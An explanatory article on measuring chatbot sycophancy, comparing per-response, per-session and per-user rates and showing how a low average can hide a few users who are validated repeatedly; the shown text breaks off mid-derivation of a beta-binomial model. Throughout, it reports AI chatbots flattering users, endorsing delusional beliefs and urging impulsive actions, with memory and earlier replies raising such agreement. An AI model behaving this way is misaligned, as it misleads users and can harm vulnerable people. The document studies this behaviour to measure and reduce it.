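# Counting sycophancy by response, session and user: how a low average rate can hide repeated exposure

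## What does a sycophancy rate count?

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that a chatbot gives because the user wants it, beyond what the facts or merits support. It is hard to train away, partly because people like it and companies use people's ratings in training. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated sycophantic replies as better than non-sycophantic ones. A sycophancy rate measures how common the behaviour is, as a fraction of messages, conversations or people. The same week of chats gives a different rate for each.

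Companies began to measure sycophancy in deployed chatbots after an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its deployment evaluations had tracked sycophancy. By August, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a measurement of sycophancy in real traffic.

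### What counts as sycophantic

Warmth alone does not make a reply sycophantic. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes that their advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to their paper is already clear enough for a top conference. An appropriate reply mentions the introduction's strengths, then suggests checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' concerns. A sycophantic reply agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and advises against spending much time on revision. Both replies are friendly, but the second treats an open question as settled when nothing in the exchange supports that.

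Li and colleagues turn this into a test with three conditions: the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference or a view of themselves), the reply moves toward the cue, and that move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or due caution. Three annotators applied the test to 48 items. Their agreement on the final label, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue. So even careful readers with written guidelines will count somewhat different numbers of sycophantic replies in the same set.

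A sycophancy rate also depends on where the threshold for sycophancy is set. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, sort replies into critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. They treat the middle level, polite and mildly warm support, as socially appropriate. If the threshold were lowered to include that level, the same chatbot would have a higher rate because much ordinary kindness would be counted as sycophancy.

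### How a classifier labels responses and sessions

Researchers use a second language model, with written instructions, to read millions of private chats instead of reading them by hand. They call this model a classifier, a grader or a judge. It can assess one response (a single message from the chatbot) or a whole session (one conversation thread).

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, show how the first kind works. Their classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey", but the same procedure can be applied to sycophancy. The prompt contains a stretch of conversation with the last message marked, and asks one question about that message, using the earlier messages only as context. The classifier answers yes, no or unsure.

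Anthropic graded whole conversations in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Its classifier judged whether Claude, the company's chatbot, was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Other session-level graders return a score instead of a yes or no. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for example, a model reads the full transcript and rates the chatbot's agreement from 1 to 9, and any score above 5 indicates sycophancy.

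Researchers can also label every response and then derive a label for the session. Phang and colleagues did this in their controlled trial, where one flagged message was enough to flag the conversation. As they point out, this rule makes long sessions look worse even if nothing in them is wrong. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another. A harmless session with 10 messages then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance of a false flag, or about 10%. With 50 messages, the chance is about 39%. Heavy users tend to have long sessions, so their sessions are more likely to be falsely flagged.

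Their remedy is to ask how likely a flag would be if one looked at only K messages, drawn at random from the N in the session. If m of the N carry a flag, the session scores

1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A session of 50 messages with one flag scores 0.2 for K = 10, where the simple rule would give it 1. When Phang and colleagues rescored their data this way, the heaviest users came out relatively lower, though the general pattern across light and heavy users held.

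Classifier errors also affect rates counted by response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), three people and a model grader labelled 299 examples for inappropriate agreement. The human majority found it in 44% of the examples, and the grader found it somewhat more often. A slight excess matters little when nearly half the examples are positive, but in ordinary traffic, where sycophancy may be rarer, false positives could make up much of the measured rate. If 1% of responses are truly sycophantic, a classifier that catches all of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will give a rate of about 2%.

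### Four rates from the same data

In chat data, each response belongs to a session, each session belongs to a user, and the user's sessions fall within some period, such as a week. Responses in the same session share a topic and a history, and responses to the same user reflect that person's habits, so they tend to resemble one another. The intraclass correlation measures how strong this resemblance is. A spreadsheet with one row per response doesn't show this grouping unless it also has columns for session and user.

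Over a stated period, each user i of N users receives nᵢ responses, of which yᵢ are sycophantic, and holds sᵢ sessions, of which fᵢ meet a stated criterion. Here the criterion is at least one sycophantic response. The following data for three invented users over one week show how the rates can differ.

| User | Responses (nᵢ) | Sycophantic responses (yᵢ) | User's own rate (yᵢ / nᵢ) | Sessions (sᵢ) | Sessions with at least one (fᵢ) |
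|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Cleo | 10 | 1 | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 21 | | 20 | 5 |

The per-response rate is the number of sycophantic responses divided by the number of all responses. The per-session rate is the share of sessions that meet the criterion. The per-user rate is the share of users who receive at least k sycophantic responses within the period. The user-averaged rate is the mean of the users' individual rates.

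| Rate | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response | Σyᵢ / Σnᵢ | 21 / 120 | 17.5% |
| Per-session | Σfᵢ / Σsᵢ | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| Per-user, k = 1 | (number of users with yᵢ ≥ 1) / N | 2 / 3 | 67% |
| User-averaged | (1/N) Σ(yᵢ / nᵢ) | (20% + 0% + 10%) / 3 | 10% |

All four rates are valid, but they measure different things. The 17.5% is the share of the model's responses that are sycophantic in the traffic it actually gets. The 25% describes how sessions go, and the 67% describes what happens to users over the week. The 10% is the chance of finding a sycophantic reply when picking a user at random and then picking one of the responses that user received, which weights Ben and Ana equally.

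Unlike the per-response rate, the per-session rate depends on how the sycophantic responses are distributed across sessions. Ana's 20 fell in four of her sessions. If they had been spread two to a session, all ten of her sessions would have met the criterion and the per-session rate would have been 11 in 20, or 55%. If they had filled two sessions completely, it would have been 3 in 20, or 15%. The per-response rate is 17.5% in all three cases.

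The per-response rate gives heavy users more weight than the user-averaged rate does. Ana accounts for 100 of the 120 responses, so her 20% rate gets five-sixths of the weight in the first figure but only a third in the second. The gap between the two rates equals the covariance between nᵢ and the users' own rates, divided by the mean of nᵢ. Here that is 3 / 40, or 7.5 percentage points. If heavy and light users met sycophancy at the same rate, the covariance would be zero and the two rates would be equal. A per-response rate well above the user-averaged rate is therefore a sign that a larger share of heavy users' responses are sycophantic than of light users'.

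The choice of average can reverse a conclusion. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, studied the same two averages for eBay, in experiments that randomly assigned users to one of two versions of a website. In their small example, the old version has one user with 200 events in 300 observations and another with 10 in 30. The new version has one user with 20 in 24 and another with 100 in 200. If the observations are responses and the events are sycophantic ones, the new version looks better when all responses are pooled, because the rate falls from 64% to 54%, but worse when the users' rates are averaged, because the average rises from 50% to 67%.

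Nie and colleagues consider both averages useful and treat them as two estimates of a single underlying mean. That works if every user has the same chance of the event, which is doubtful for sycophancy because people bring different topics to a chatbot and press it to different degrees. If users' chances differ, the two averages measure different things, and more data will not make them converge. The user-averaged rate is also sensitive to classifier errors. Cleo's 10% comes from one sycophantic response, so a single error would have changed it to 0% or 20%.

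Some published figures do not fit neatly into one of the four definitions. For their user-level statistics, Phang and colleagues computed the share of each user's conversations that were flagged, which is a user-averaged rate that counts sessions instead of responses. They also note that they counted flags in their trial by conversation, while the companion paper on the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), counts them by message. A reader comparing the two papers could mistake this difference in units for a difference in results.

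A sycophancy rate also depends on which responses are in the denominator. Cheng and colleagues report an "action endorsement rate", the share of responses that explicitly affirm what the user did, out of those that take an explicit position either way. On their set of 3,027 general requests for advice, the median model had only 885 responses in the denominator. This denominator suits their question, which was how models judge people's actions when they do judge them, but the resulting rate is not the share of all advice that is sycophantic. This part of their work also can't produce a per-user rate, because the researchers sent the models prepared prompts instead of following users' chats over time.

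### Why a per-user rate needs a period and a threshold

A per-user rate depends on how many sycophantic responses a user must receive to count as exposed. If one is enough, the rate for Ana, Ben and Cleo is two thirds, which sounds alarming but counts Cleo, who received one, the same as Ana, who received twenty. With a threshold of five, the rate drops to one third, and with a threshold of 25 it is zero.

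The period matters just as much. If a user gets 20 responses a week, each with an independent 1% chance of being sycophantic, the chance of at least one sycophantic response in a week is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over ten weeks it is 87%, and over a year it exceeds 99.99%. Given enough time, the per-user rate among people who keep using the chatbot approaches 100%, however rare the behaviour is. A higher threshold only delays this. The same user has about a 98% chance of getting at least five sycophantic responses in a year. "At least five in a week" is much harder to meet, because the responses must come close together.

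A company that reports a per-user rate should also state who counts as a user. Someone who opened the chatbot once in the week had little chance to reach any threshold, so a company that includes many such people will report a lower rate than one that counts only regular users.

A per-response rate of 1% could mean that everybody gets an occasional sycophantic reply or that a few people get nearly all of them. A per-user rate can distinguish between these cases once the period, the threshold and the population are fixed.

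## How can a 1% rate hide users who are validated again and again?

To see how very different groups of users can share one per-response rate, suppose user i receives Nᵢ responses in a week (the nᵢ of the tables above), and each has probability pᵢ of being sycophantic. That user can expect Nᵢpᵢ sycophantic responses, and the expected per-response rate over all users is

ΣNᵢpᵢ / ΣNᵢ

With 100,000 users, this formula combines 200,000 numbers into one, so a reader can infer almost nothing about any particular user's pᵢ from a result of 1%.

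The probability pᵢ is a tendency, so it can differ from the rate observed in the user's chats in a given week. Someone with pᵢ = 1% and 20 responses usually gets no sycophantic responses, an observed rate of 0%, and occasionally gets one, an observed rate of 5%.

### Two populations with the same 1%

Take 100,000 users who each receive 20 responses in a week, two million responses in all. In the uniform case, every user has p = 1%. In the concentrated case, 1,000 users have p = 80% and the other 99,000 have p = 0.2%. The expected numbers of sycophantic responses are:

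Uniform: 100,000 × 20 × 0.01 = 20,000

Concentrated: (1,000 × 20 × 0.8) + (99,000 × 20 × 0.002) = 16,000 + 3,960 = 19,960

The per-response rates are 1% and 0.998%. A company that rounds to one decimal place would publish 1.0% for both.

To count the users behind these totals, we assume for now that each user's responses are independent. The chance of at least one sycophantic response in the week is then about 18% for p = 1%, 3.9% for p = 0.2%, and practically 100% for p = 80%. The chance of at least k sycophantic responses out of 20 is the sum of the binomial probabilities C(20, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ for j from k to 20. Multiplying each group's chance by its number of users gives the expected number of users affected.

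| Sycophantic responses in the week | Users in the uniform case | Users in the concentrated case |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18,209 (18.2%) | 4,886 (4.9%) |
| At least 2 | 1,686 | 1,073 |
| At least 3 | 100 | 1,001 |
| At least 5 | 0.14 | 1,000 |
| At least 10 | 0 | 999 |

At 0.14 users a week, one user in the whole population would reach five about every seven weeks. In the concentrated case, 1,000 people reach five every week, and they average 16 each.

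With a threshold of one sycophantic response, the uniform case has almost four times as many exposed users as the concentrated case. When the threshold rises from two to three, the concentrated case has more. The 1,000 users with p = 80% receive 16,000 of the 19,960 sycophantic responses in the concentrated case, but each user counts only once among the people exposed. The other 3,960 responses reach 3,886 people.

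For a fixed average rate of sycophantic responses, any variation in the rate between users lowers the share of users who are ever exposed. As a user's rate p rises, their chance of getting at least one sycophantic response climbs steeply and then flattens, because each user counts as exposed only once. When everyone gets 20 independent responses and the average p is 1%, the share exposed cannot exceed 18.2%, the figure when all users have the same rate. Suppose a company changes its model and the share of users ever exposed falls from 18% to 5%, while the per-response rate stays at 1%. The same number of sycophantic responses now goes to fewer people, who each get more of them, even though the drop looks like progress.

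Many other populations would produce the same total. If 10,000 users had p = 10% and everyone else had p = 0, the per-response rate would still be 1%. About 8.8% of all users would get at least one sycophantic response, and about 430 users would get five or more.

### Heavy use without a higher rate

A user can also reach five sycophantic responses just by using the chatbot a lot. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks. The lightest user sent 14 queries and the heaviest sent 277. If each query got one response, and every response had a 1% chance of being sycophantic, the heaviest user would have about a 15% chance of getting at least five sycophantic responses. The lightest user would have almost no chance.

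In the running example, suppose p is still 1% for everyone and there are still two million responses, but 5,000 users now receive 210 each (30 a day) and the other 95,000 receive 10 each. The per-response rate is still 1%. About 13.5% of users get at least one sycophantic response, and about 306 people, nearly all of them heavy users, get five or more.

These 306 people have the same kind of count as the 1,000 in the concentrated case, but they also received far more responses that were not sycophantic. A heavy user with five sycophantic responses has also had about 205 non-sycophantic ones, while a user with p = 80% has had about four. The user-averaged rate has an expected value of about 1% in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at Nᵢ and pᵢ together.

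When heavy use and a high p occur together, their effects multiply. If the 5,000 heavy users had p = 2% instead of 1%, each user's chance of reaching five in a week would rise from 6% to 41%, and the number who reach five would rise from about 306 to about 2,050. The overall rate would rise only to about 1.5%. Heavy use and a high p may well occur together, since people tend to prefer sycophantic replies and may come back for more.

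### Topic and the way a user writes

In the concentrated case, p must differ hugely between users, at 80% for some and 0.2% for others. Experiments with prepared prompts can't measure p for the users of a real chatbot, but they show which factors change it, some of them by a large amount.

The simplest cause is that people talk about different things. Suppose the chatbot has the same rate rₜ on topic t for everybody, and user i spends a share wᵢₜ of their responses on that topic. Then

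pᵢ = Σₜ wᵢₜ rₜ

If the sycophancy rate is 80% on one narrow subject and 0.2% on everything else, a user who gets half their responses on that subject has a p of about 40%, while a user who never raises it has a p of 0.2%. Since people return to the same worries and projects, the gap can last for weeks.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which the user's distress grew, some with delusional beliefs and some without. Among the replies in which open-source models validated the user, 73–81% were unsafe in the delusional conversations, against 28–38% in those with distress alone. These percentages count only replies that validated the user, so they are not sycophancy rates. But they show that a model's habit of validating feelings can be much more dangerous for one user than for another, depending on the subject, even when the emotional tone is similar.

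*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of ChatGPT by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, examined whole conversations. The team started them from 14 opening messages: five about conspiracies, five suggesting mania or psychosis, and four on more open-ended themes such as AI consciousness. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user and kept each conversation going for 20 turns. Research assistants pasted its messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website, running each scenario once with ChatGPT-4o and once with ChatGPT-5. The team also ran the same 14 scenarios through the API, the interface that software developers use, for a total of 56 conversations.

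Two assistants graded every reply, marking each instance of sycophancy with a strength from 1 to 3. On the website, the average score per turn was 1.66 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.78 for ChatGPT-5. One reply could contain several instances, and a single strong one counted as much as three mild ones, so a score of 0.78 does not mean that 78% of replies were sycophantic.

For repeated exposure, the spread between conversations matters more than the average. The audit's standard errors imply a standard deviation across the 14 conversations of about 0.9 for ChatGPT-4o, against an average of 1.66, and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5, against an average of 0.78. These spreads are large, so a user's experience could depend heavily on which conversation they were having. The drop in the average between the two models could mean that every conversation improved by about half, or that some improved a lot and others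 hardly at all.

The subject of the conversation partly explains this. Across all the graded behaviours, ChatGPT-4o showed more harmful than helpful behaviour in all five conspiracy conversations, but more helpful than harmful behaviour in three of the five about mania or psychosis. ChatGPT-5 was more consistent across those two groups, but came much closer to ChatGPT-4o in open-ended intellectual exploration. Chance accounts for some of these differences, because there was only one conversation per scenario and model on the website. The grading was also unreliable, as the two assistants' agreement on whether a reply contained any sycophancy had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

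Users also differ in how they phrase their messages. *From Preference Data to Personalization* used 3,298 messages written to elicit undue agreement, and varied whether the user seemed open to disagreement. Without any personal context, 14 models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time when the user seemed open to it. Both rates are far higher than one would expect in ordinary traffic, because the researchers designed the messages to be difficult. But a person who habitually writes as though the matter is settled brings that habit to every session. Anthropic also found that sycophancy in real conversations varied with the topic and with whether the user pushed back.

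### Earlier agreement in the same session

So far we have assumed that each response is independent of the one before. In a real session, the model's earlier replies are part of its input, so one sycophantic reply may make another more likely.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each model, they generated 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns, ordering the questions by similarity so that each conversation stayed on a theme. In one version, the simulated user proposed a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers recorded whether the model agreed.

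They then treated the conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends on the present one. About 13% of answers were sycophantic overall, but the rate was 25% after a sycophantic answer and 11% after a non-sycophantic one. If answers were independent, the chance that the next two would both be sycophantic would be 0.13², or 1.7%. Under the Markov chain, that chance is 0.25², or about 6%, after a sycophantic answer.

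Some of this repetition could come from the questions themselves, since a model that gives a sycophantic answer to one question may well do the same on a similar one. To check, Simhi and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The model still tended to repeat what it had done before. This tendency weakened when they shuffled the questions so that the conversation moved between unrelated topics. A user who stays on one subject is therefore more likely to get a run of sycophantic replies than one who asks about many.

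The effect varies by model. In the same test with wrong answers, a sycophantic reply raised the chance of another by 14 percentage points in the open models and 5 points in GPT-5, but did not raise it in Claude Opus 4.5. Carryover was stronger when the user's answer was correct, but agreeing with a correct answer is not sycophantic.

In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), 6.99% of responses to medical questions were sycophantic in multi-turn exchanges, compared with 2.53% in single-turn ones. The multi-turn rate ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. For most of these models, a test with single questions would have underestimated sycophancy in longer conversations.

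*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer conversation history had no effect on sycophancy distinguishable from zero. The study used real transcripts from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Current models wrote the next reply at many points in those conversations, with varying amounts of the earlier transcript included. The analysis separated the length of the history from how often the chatbot had already behaved in the same way. An extra 100 messages did raise delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and behaviour such as romantic affinity by about 6.

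These findings may be compatible, because what the chatbot has already said may matter more for sycophancy than the number of messages. Moore and colleagues also chose transcripts that contained the harmful behaviour, so they could not observe how an ordinary long conversation becomes sycophantic.

Carryover can make a week's data look like the concentrated case even if no user has a lasting tendency. Suppose that each week a new random set of 1,000 users has sessions with an 80% rate. Each week's counts would match the concentrated case exactly, but over a year about 41% of users would have at least one such week. If the same 1,000 people were affected every week, the share would be 1%, but those people would be far worse off.

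### Stored memory

Carryover within a session stops when the user opens a new chat, unless something brings earlier material into it. Many chatbots now have a memory feature that saves facts about the user and adds them to later conversations.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect with the real chats of their 38 students, who had used GPT 4.1 Mini for everyday questions. They made a short memory profile from each student's two weeks of messages. They then asked five models for advice on 10 personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

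| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the full chat history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

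For the first three models, a profile summarising the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise had more effect than the facts in the profile. Filling the context with synthetic conversations that held no information about the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

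*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found more sycophancy with memory than with the plain chat history, across three memory systems and five models. A substantial part of the increase came from the step in which the system extracts memories from the chat. This may be because the extracted memories keep the user's opinions but drop the discussion around them.

The effect was smaller in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which used invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. It rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else had little effect. When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the increase over the baseline shrank to 2.42 points.

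The effect of memory also depends on the kind of sycophancy. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personal information made models validate the user's emotions more and hedge more in replies to the same kind of Reddit post, but it did not make them more willing to accept the user's framing of the conflict. A classifier that looks for acceptance of the user's framing would therefore miss a memory effect that a classifier for emotional validation would find.

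Memory can also let one mistake affect many later sessions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes AI agents that accept a user's claim, write it into their notes and rely on the note in a later chat, without access to the original conversation. Its benchmark of 1,600 multi-turn tasks tests for this. The mistake can recur for as long as the agent keeps the note.

This evidence shows that memory can raise p, but not that it concentrates sycophancy on a few people. If memory raised p by the same amount for everyone who had it switched on, the higher rate would be shared by that whole group, which might include most regular users. Finding a small group with a very high p would require measuring how much the effect varies from one person's memory to another's, which an average increase doesn't show.

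### Personal instructions

Users can also tell a chatbot how to behave, and many services apply such instructions to every new chat. The closest experiment, in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), varied how the prompt framed the exchange. On selected topics, a model agreed with the user in 93% of trials when the prompt presented the exchange as a casual chat with a friend, compared with 5% for a neutral frame and 2% for an expert frame.

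That gap is close to the one in the concentrated case. The test used topics on which the model was prone to agree, and it put the frame in the prompt instead of a saved setting, but a saved instruction also reaches the model as text. A user who asks the chatbot to talk like a supportive friend could plausibly have a much higher p than one who asks the same questions with the default settings.

It is hard to predict whether giving a particular model a personality will raise or lower its sycophancy. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small open-weight models with personalities that varied in agreeableness. More agreeable personalities were clearly more sycophantic in some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, but the link was much weaker in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. For some models, an explicit personality reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt.

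About 8% of the discussions analysed in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) concerned custom prompts or instructions meant to reduce flattery. One user had configured the chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning and reported that it now pushed back. These are users' own impressions, with no measured rates to support them. If the instructions work, they lower p only for people who already worry about sycophancy.

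### Different rates do not show that a model singles people out

In the concentrated case, the chatbot doesn't need to pick out 1,000 people to flatter. It responds to the text it receives, and some people's text draws more agreement. The topic formula gives very different values of pᵢ even when the model answers the same question identically for everyone. Differences in phrasing, earlier replies and saved instructions can also make pᵢ vary between users.

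A researcher would test for unequal treatment by holding the messages fixed and changing only who the user appears to be. Jain and colleagues came close to this by placing each student's context before the same 10 conflicts. They found no significant association between the change in sycophancy and the students' gender or political views, but with 38 students, they could have missed a modest difference.

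Personalisation makes this distinction less clear. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the model agreed more when given the profile of the user who wrote the message, but hardly more when given a stranger's profile. The model therefore treated people differently based on what it knew about them, but that does not require any aim of flattering a particular person. Another user with the same profile and message would be equally likely to get agreement.

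## Which measures show that exposure is concentrated in a few users?

The uniform and concentrated cases both have a 1% rate but differ in nearly every measure of how exposure is spread over users. A user's exposure is the number of sycophantic responses they receive in the week. The table gives the expected values for 100,000 users with 20 responses each. The last two rows assume that every user keeps the same p the following week.

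| Measure | Uniform case | Concentrated case |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least 5 sycophantic responses | 0.14 | 1,000 |
| 95th percentile of exposure | 1 | 0 |
| 99.5th percentile of exposure | 2 | 16 |
| Share of sycophantic responses that go to the most exposed 1% | 10.5% | 80% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Effective number of users | 16,800 | 1,500 |
| Of users with at least 1, share with at least 1 again next week | 18% | 24% |
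| Of users with at least 5, share with at least 5 again next week | almost 0% | almost 100% |

### Thresholds and percentiles

The share of users with at least k sycophantic responses is the easiest of these measures to explain, but it ignores how far a user exceeds k, as with Ana and Cleo. The choice of k can also reverse the comparison between the two cases. A company can avoid most of these problems by publishing the share at several thresholds, such as 1, 3, 5 and 10.

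A percentile is the level of exposure that a chosen share of users do not exceed. In the concentrated case, the 95th percentile is 0, lower than in the uniform case, because the badly affected group makes up only 1% of users. The 99.5th percentile falls in the middle of that group and is 16.

Percentiles can miss a group that is smaller than expected. If only 400 users had p = 80%, the 99.5th percentile would be 1. Percentiles can also change sharply when the group's size changes slightly. In the concentrated case, the 99th percentile falls at the edge of the group, so it would be 2 if the group had 990 members and 13 if it had 1,050.

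### The share of the most exposed and the Gini coefficient

One measure is the share of all sycophantic responses that goes to the most exposed 1% of users, here the top 1,000. In the concentrated case, they received 16,000 of 19,960, or about 80%. In the uniform case, they each received two or more by chance, for a total of about 2,100 of 20,000, or about 10.5%.

The top 1%'s share doesn't measure the total amount of sycophancy. It would stay roughly the same if sycophancy doubled for everyone, and it would fall if the chatbot became more sycophantic only towards people outside the top 1%. Classifier errors can also lower the share. Suppose the classifier in the concentrated case catches every sycophantic response but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Most of the false flags are on responses to the 99,000 ordinary users, so the measured share of the top 1% drops from 80% to 40%. The number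 of users with five or more flags stays at about 1,000, so these errors affect the threshold measure much less.

The Lorenz curve shows such shares for every group size. It ranks users from least to most exposed and plots the percentage of all sycophantic responses that the least exposed x% receive. If everyone had the same exposure, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In the uniform case, the curve stays at zero until x = 82 and then climbs to 100%. In the concentrated case, it stays at zero until x = 95, reaches about 20% at x = 99 and rises to 100% over the last 1% of users.

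The Gini coefficient condenses the curve into one number, twice the area between it and the diagonal. With yᵢ for the exposure of user i, N for the number of users and ȳ for mean exposure, it equals

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (2N²ȳ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all users have the same exposure and approaches 1 if one user among very many has all of it. Different distributions of exposure can have the same coefficient, so it doesn't show whether the most exposed group is 1% of users or 5%.

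### The effective number of users

Let sᵢ be user i's share of all sycophantic responses. The effective number of users is

1 / Σsᵢ²

If 500 users had equal shares and everyone else had none, each share would be 1/500 and the formula would give 500. When shares are unequal, the formula gives the number of equally exposed users whose shares would have the same sum of squares. In the concentrated case, that number is about 1,500. It exceeds the 1,000 badly affected people because the other users also receive a fifth of the responses.

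The number is easy to picture, and a later section includes a calculation from real chat logs. But because squaring gives the largest shares most of the weight, a few extreme accounts can lower the number sharply. You also can't tell from it whether those accounts had a high rate of sycophancy or just a lot of traffic.

### Exposure in the following week

None of the measures so far can show whether the same people are affected each week. That requires calculating what share of the users who reached a threshold in one week reach it again the next.

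With a threshold of five, the share of exposed users who are exposed again is almost 100% if the same 1,000 people have p = 80% every week, but 1% if a new random 1,000 have it each week. Every one-week measure is identical in the two cases. With a threshold of one, this share has to be compared with the share of all users who are exposed in a week. In the uniform case, both are 18%. In the concentrated case, 24% of exposed users are exposed again, while 4.9% of all users are exposed in a week, so previously exposed users are almost five times as likely to be exposed as users overall.

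The calculation requires an identifier that lasts from one week to the next, and it leaves out anyone who stops using the chatbot. If badly affected users tend to leave or open new accounts, it understates how persistent the problem is. Heavy use can raise the result. In the earlier example where everyone had p = 1% but 5,000 people received 210 responses each, about 6% of users who reached five sycophantic responses would do so again the next week, compared with 0.3% of all users.

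### Why exposure looks unequal even by chance

Even in the uniform case, where every user has the same sycophancy rate and the same number of responses, the Gini coefficient is 0.83. For comparison, Gini coefficients for national income rarely exceed about 0.6.

The Gini coefficient is 0.83 in the uniform case mainly because there are fewer sycophantic responses than users. With 20,000 such responses and 100,000 users, at least 80,000 users must receive none, however evenly the responses are spread. The Gini coefficient can never be lower than the share of users who receive none, which is 0.82 in this case. The other measures have the same problem. By chance alone, the top 1% of users receive 10.5% of the sycophantic responses instead of 1%, and the effective number of users is 16,800 instead of 100,000.

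Leaving out the unexposed users helps somewhat. Among users with at least one sycophantic response, the Gini coefficient is 0.08 in the uniform case and 0.61 in the concentrated case. But this coefficient doesn't show how many users were exposed.

Measuring over a longer period also helps distinguish concentrated exposure from uniform exposure. Over a year, with 1,040 responses per user, chance differences between users mostly even out, and the Gini coefficient in the uniform case falls to about 0.17. In the concentrated case, it is still about 0.87 if the same people are affected throughout. A company could not use this approach for new users or a newly released model without waiting a year.

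### Comparing the data with chance

A better remedy is to calculate the measure's expected value if every response were equally likely to be sycophantic, and compare it with the observed value. The calculation has to use each user's actual number of responses. Otherwise, heavy use would look like a high rate of sycophancy.

For the threshold measure there is a direct formula. If p̂ is the per-response rate in the data and user i received nᵢ responses, the expected number of users with at least k is

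Σᵢ P(Binomial(nᵢ, p̂) ≥ k)

For the other measures, shuffling is simpler. A program randomly reassigns the "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic" labels among all responses, keeping each user's number of responses the same. It then recomputes the measure and repeats the process, perhaps a thousand times. The average of the results is the value expected by chance, and their spread shows how much the measure could vary by chance.

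The next table makes this comparison for three populations, each with a rate of about 1%. The middle row shows the population with 5,000 heavy users.

| Population | Users with at least 5: actual (by chance) | Share of top 1%: actual (by chance) | Gini: actual (by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.14 (0.14) | 10.5% (10.5%) | 0.83 (0.83) |
| Heavy use, equal rates | 306 (306) | 21% (21%) | 0.90 (0.90) |
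| Concentrated | 1,000 (0.14) | 80% (10.5%) | 0.98 (0.83) |

The heavy-use population has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 and includes 306 people with sustained exposure, meaning five or more sycophantic responses. This is no more than chance would produce given how much they use the system. Lowering the general rate would therefore help these people, but looking for something distinctive about their chats would probably turn up nothing.

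An excess over chance shows that sycophantic responses cluster in some users' chats, but not why. Shuffling the labels in other ways can narrow down the cause. If the program shuffles labels only among responses on the same topic, the mix of topics can't explain any excess that remains. If it shuffles whole sessions among users instead of single responses, the runs within each session stay intact, so any excess that remains must come from differences between users' sessions.

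### Expressing the excess with a beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model puts a number on how much users' rates differ. It treats each user's rate pᵢ as a random draw from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Given pᵢ, the user's sycophantic responses follow the ordinary binomial distribution. The beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, which determine the mean rate and the intraclass correlation:

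μ = α / (α + β)

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

For a user with n responses, the variance of the number of sycophantic ones is

nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance expected from chance alone. If all users have the same rate, ρ is 0 and the total variance equals that part.

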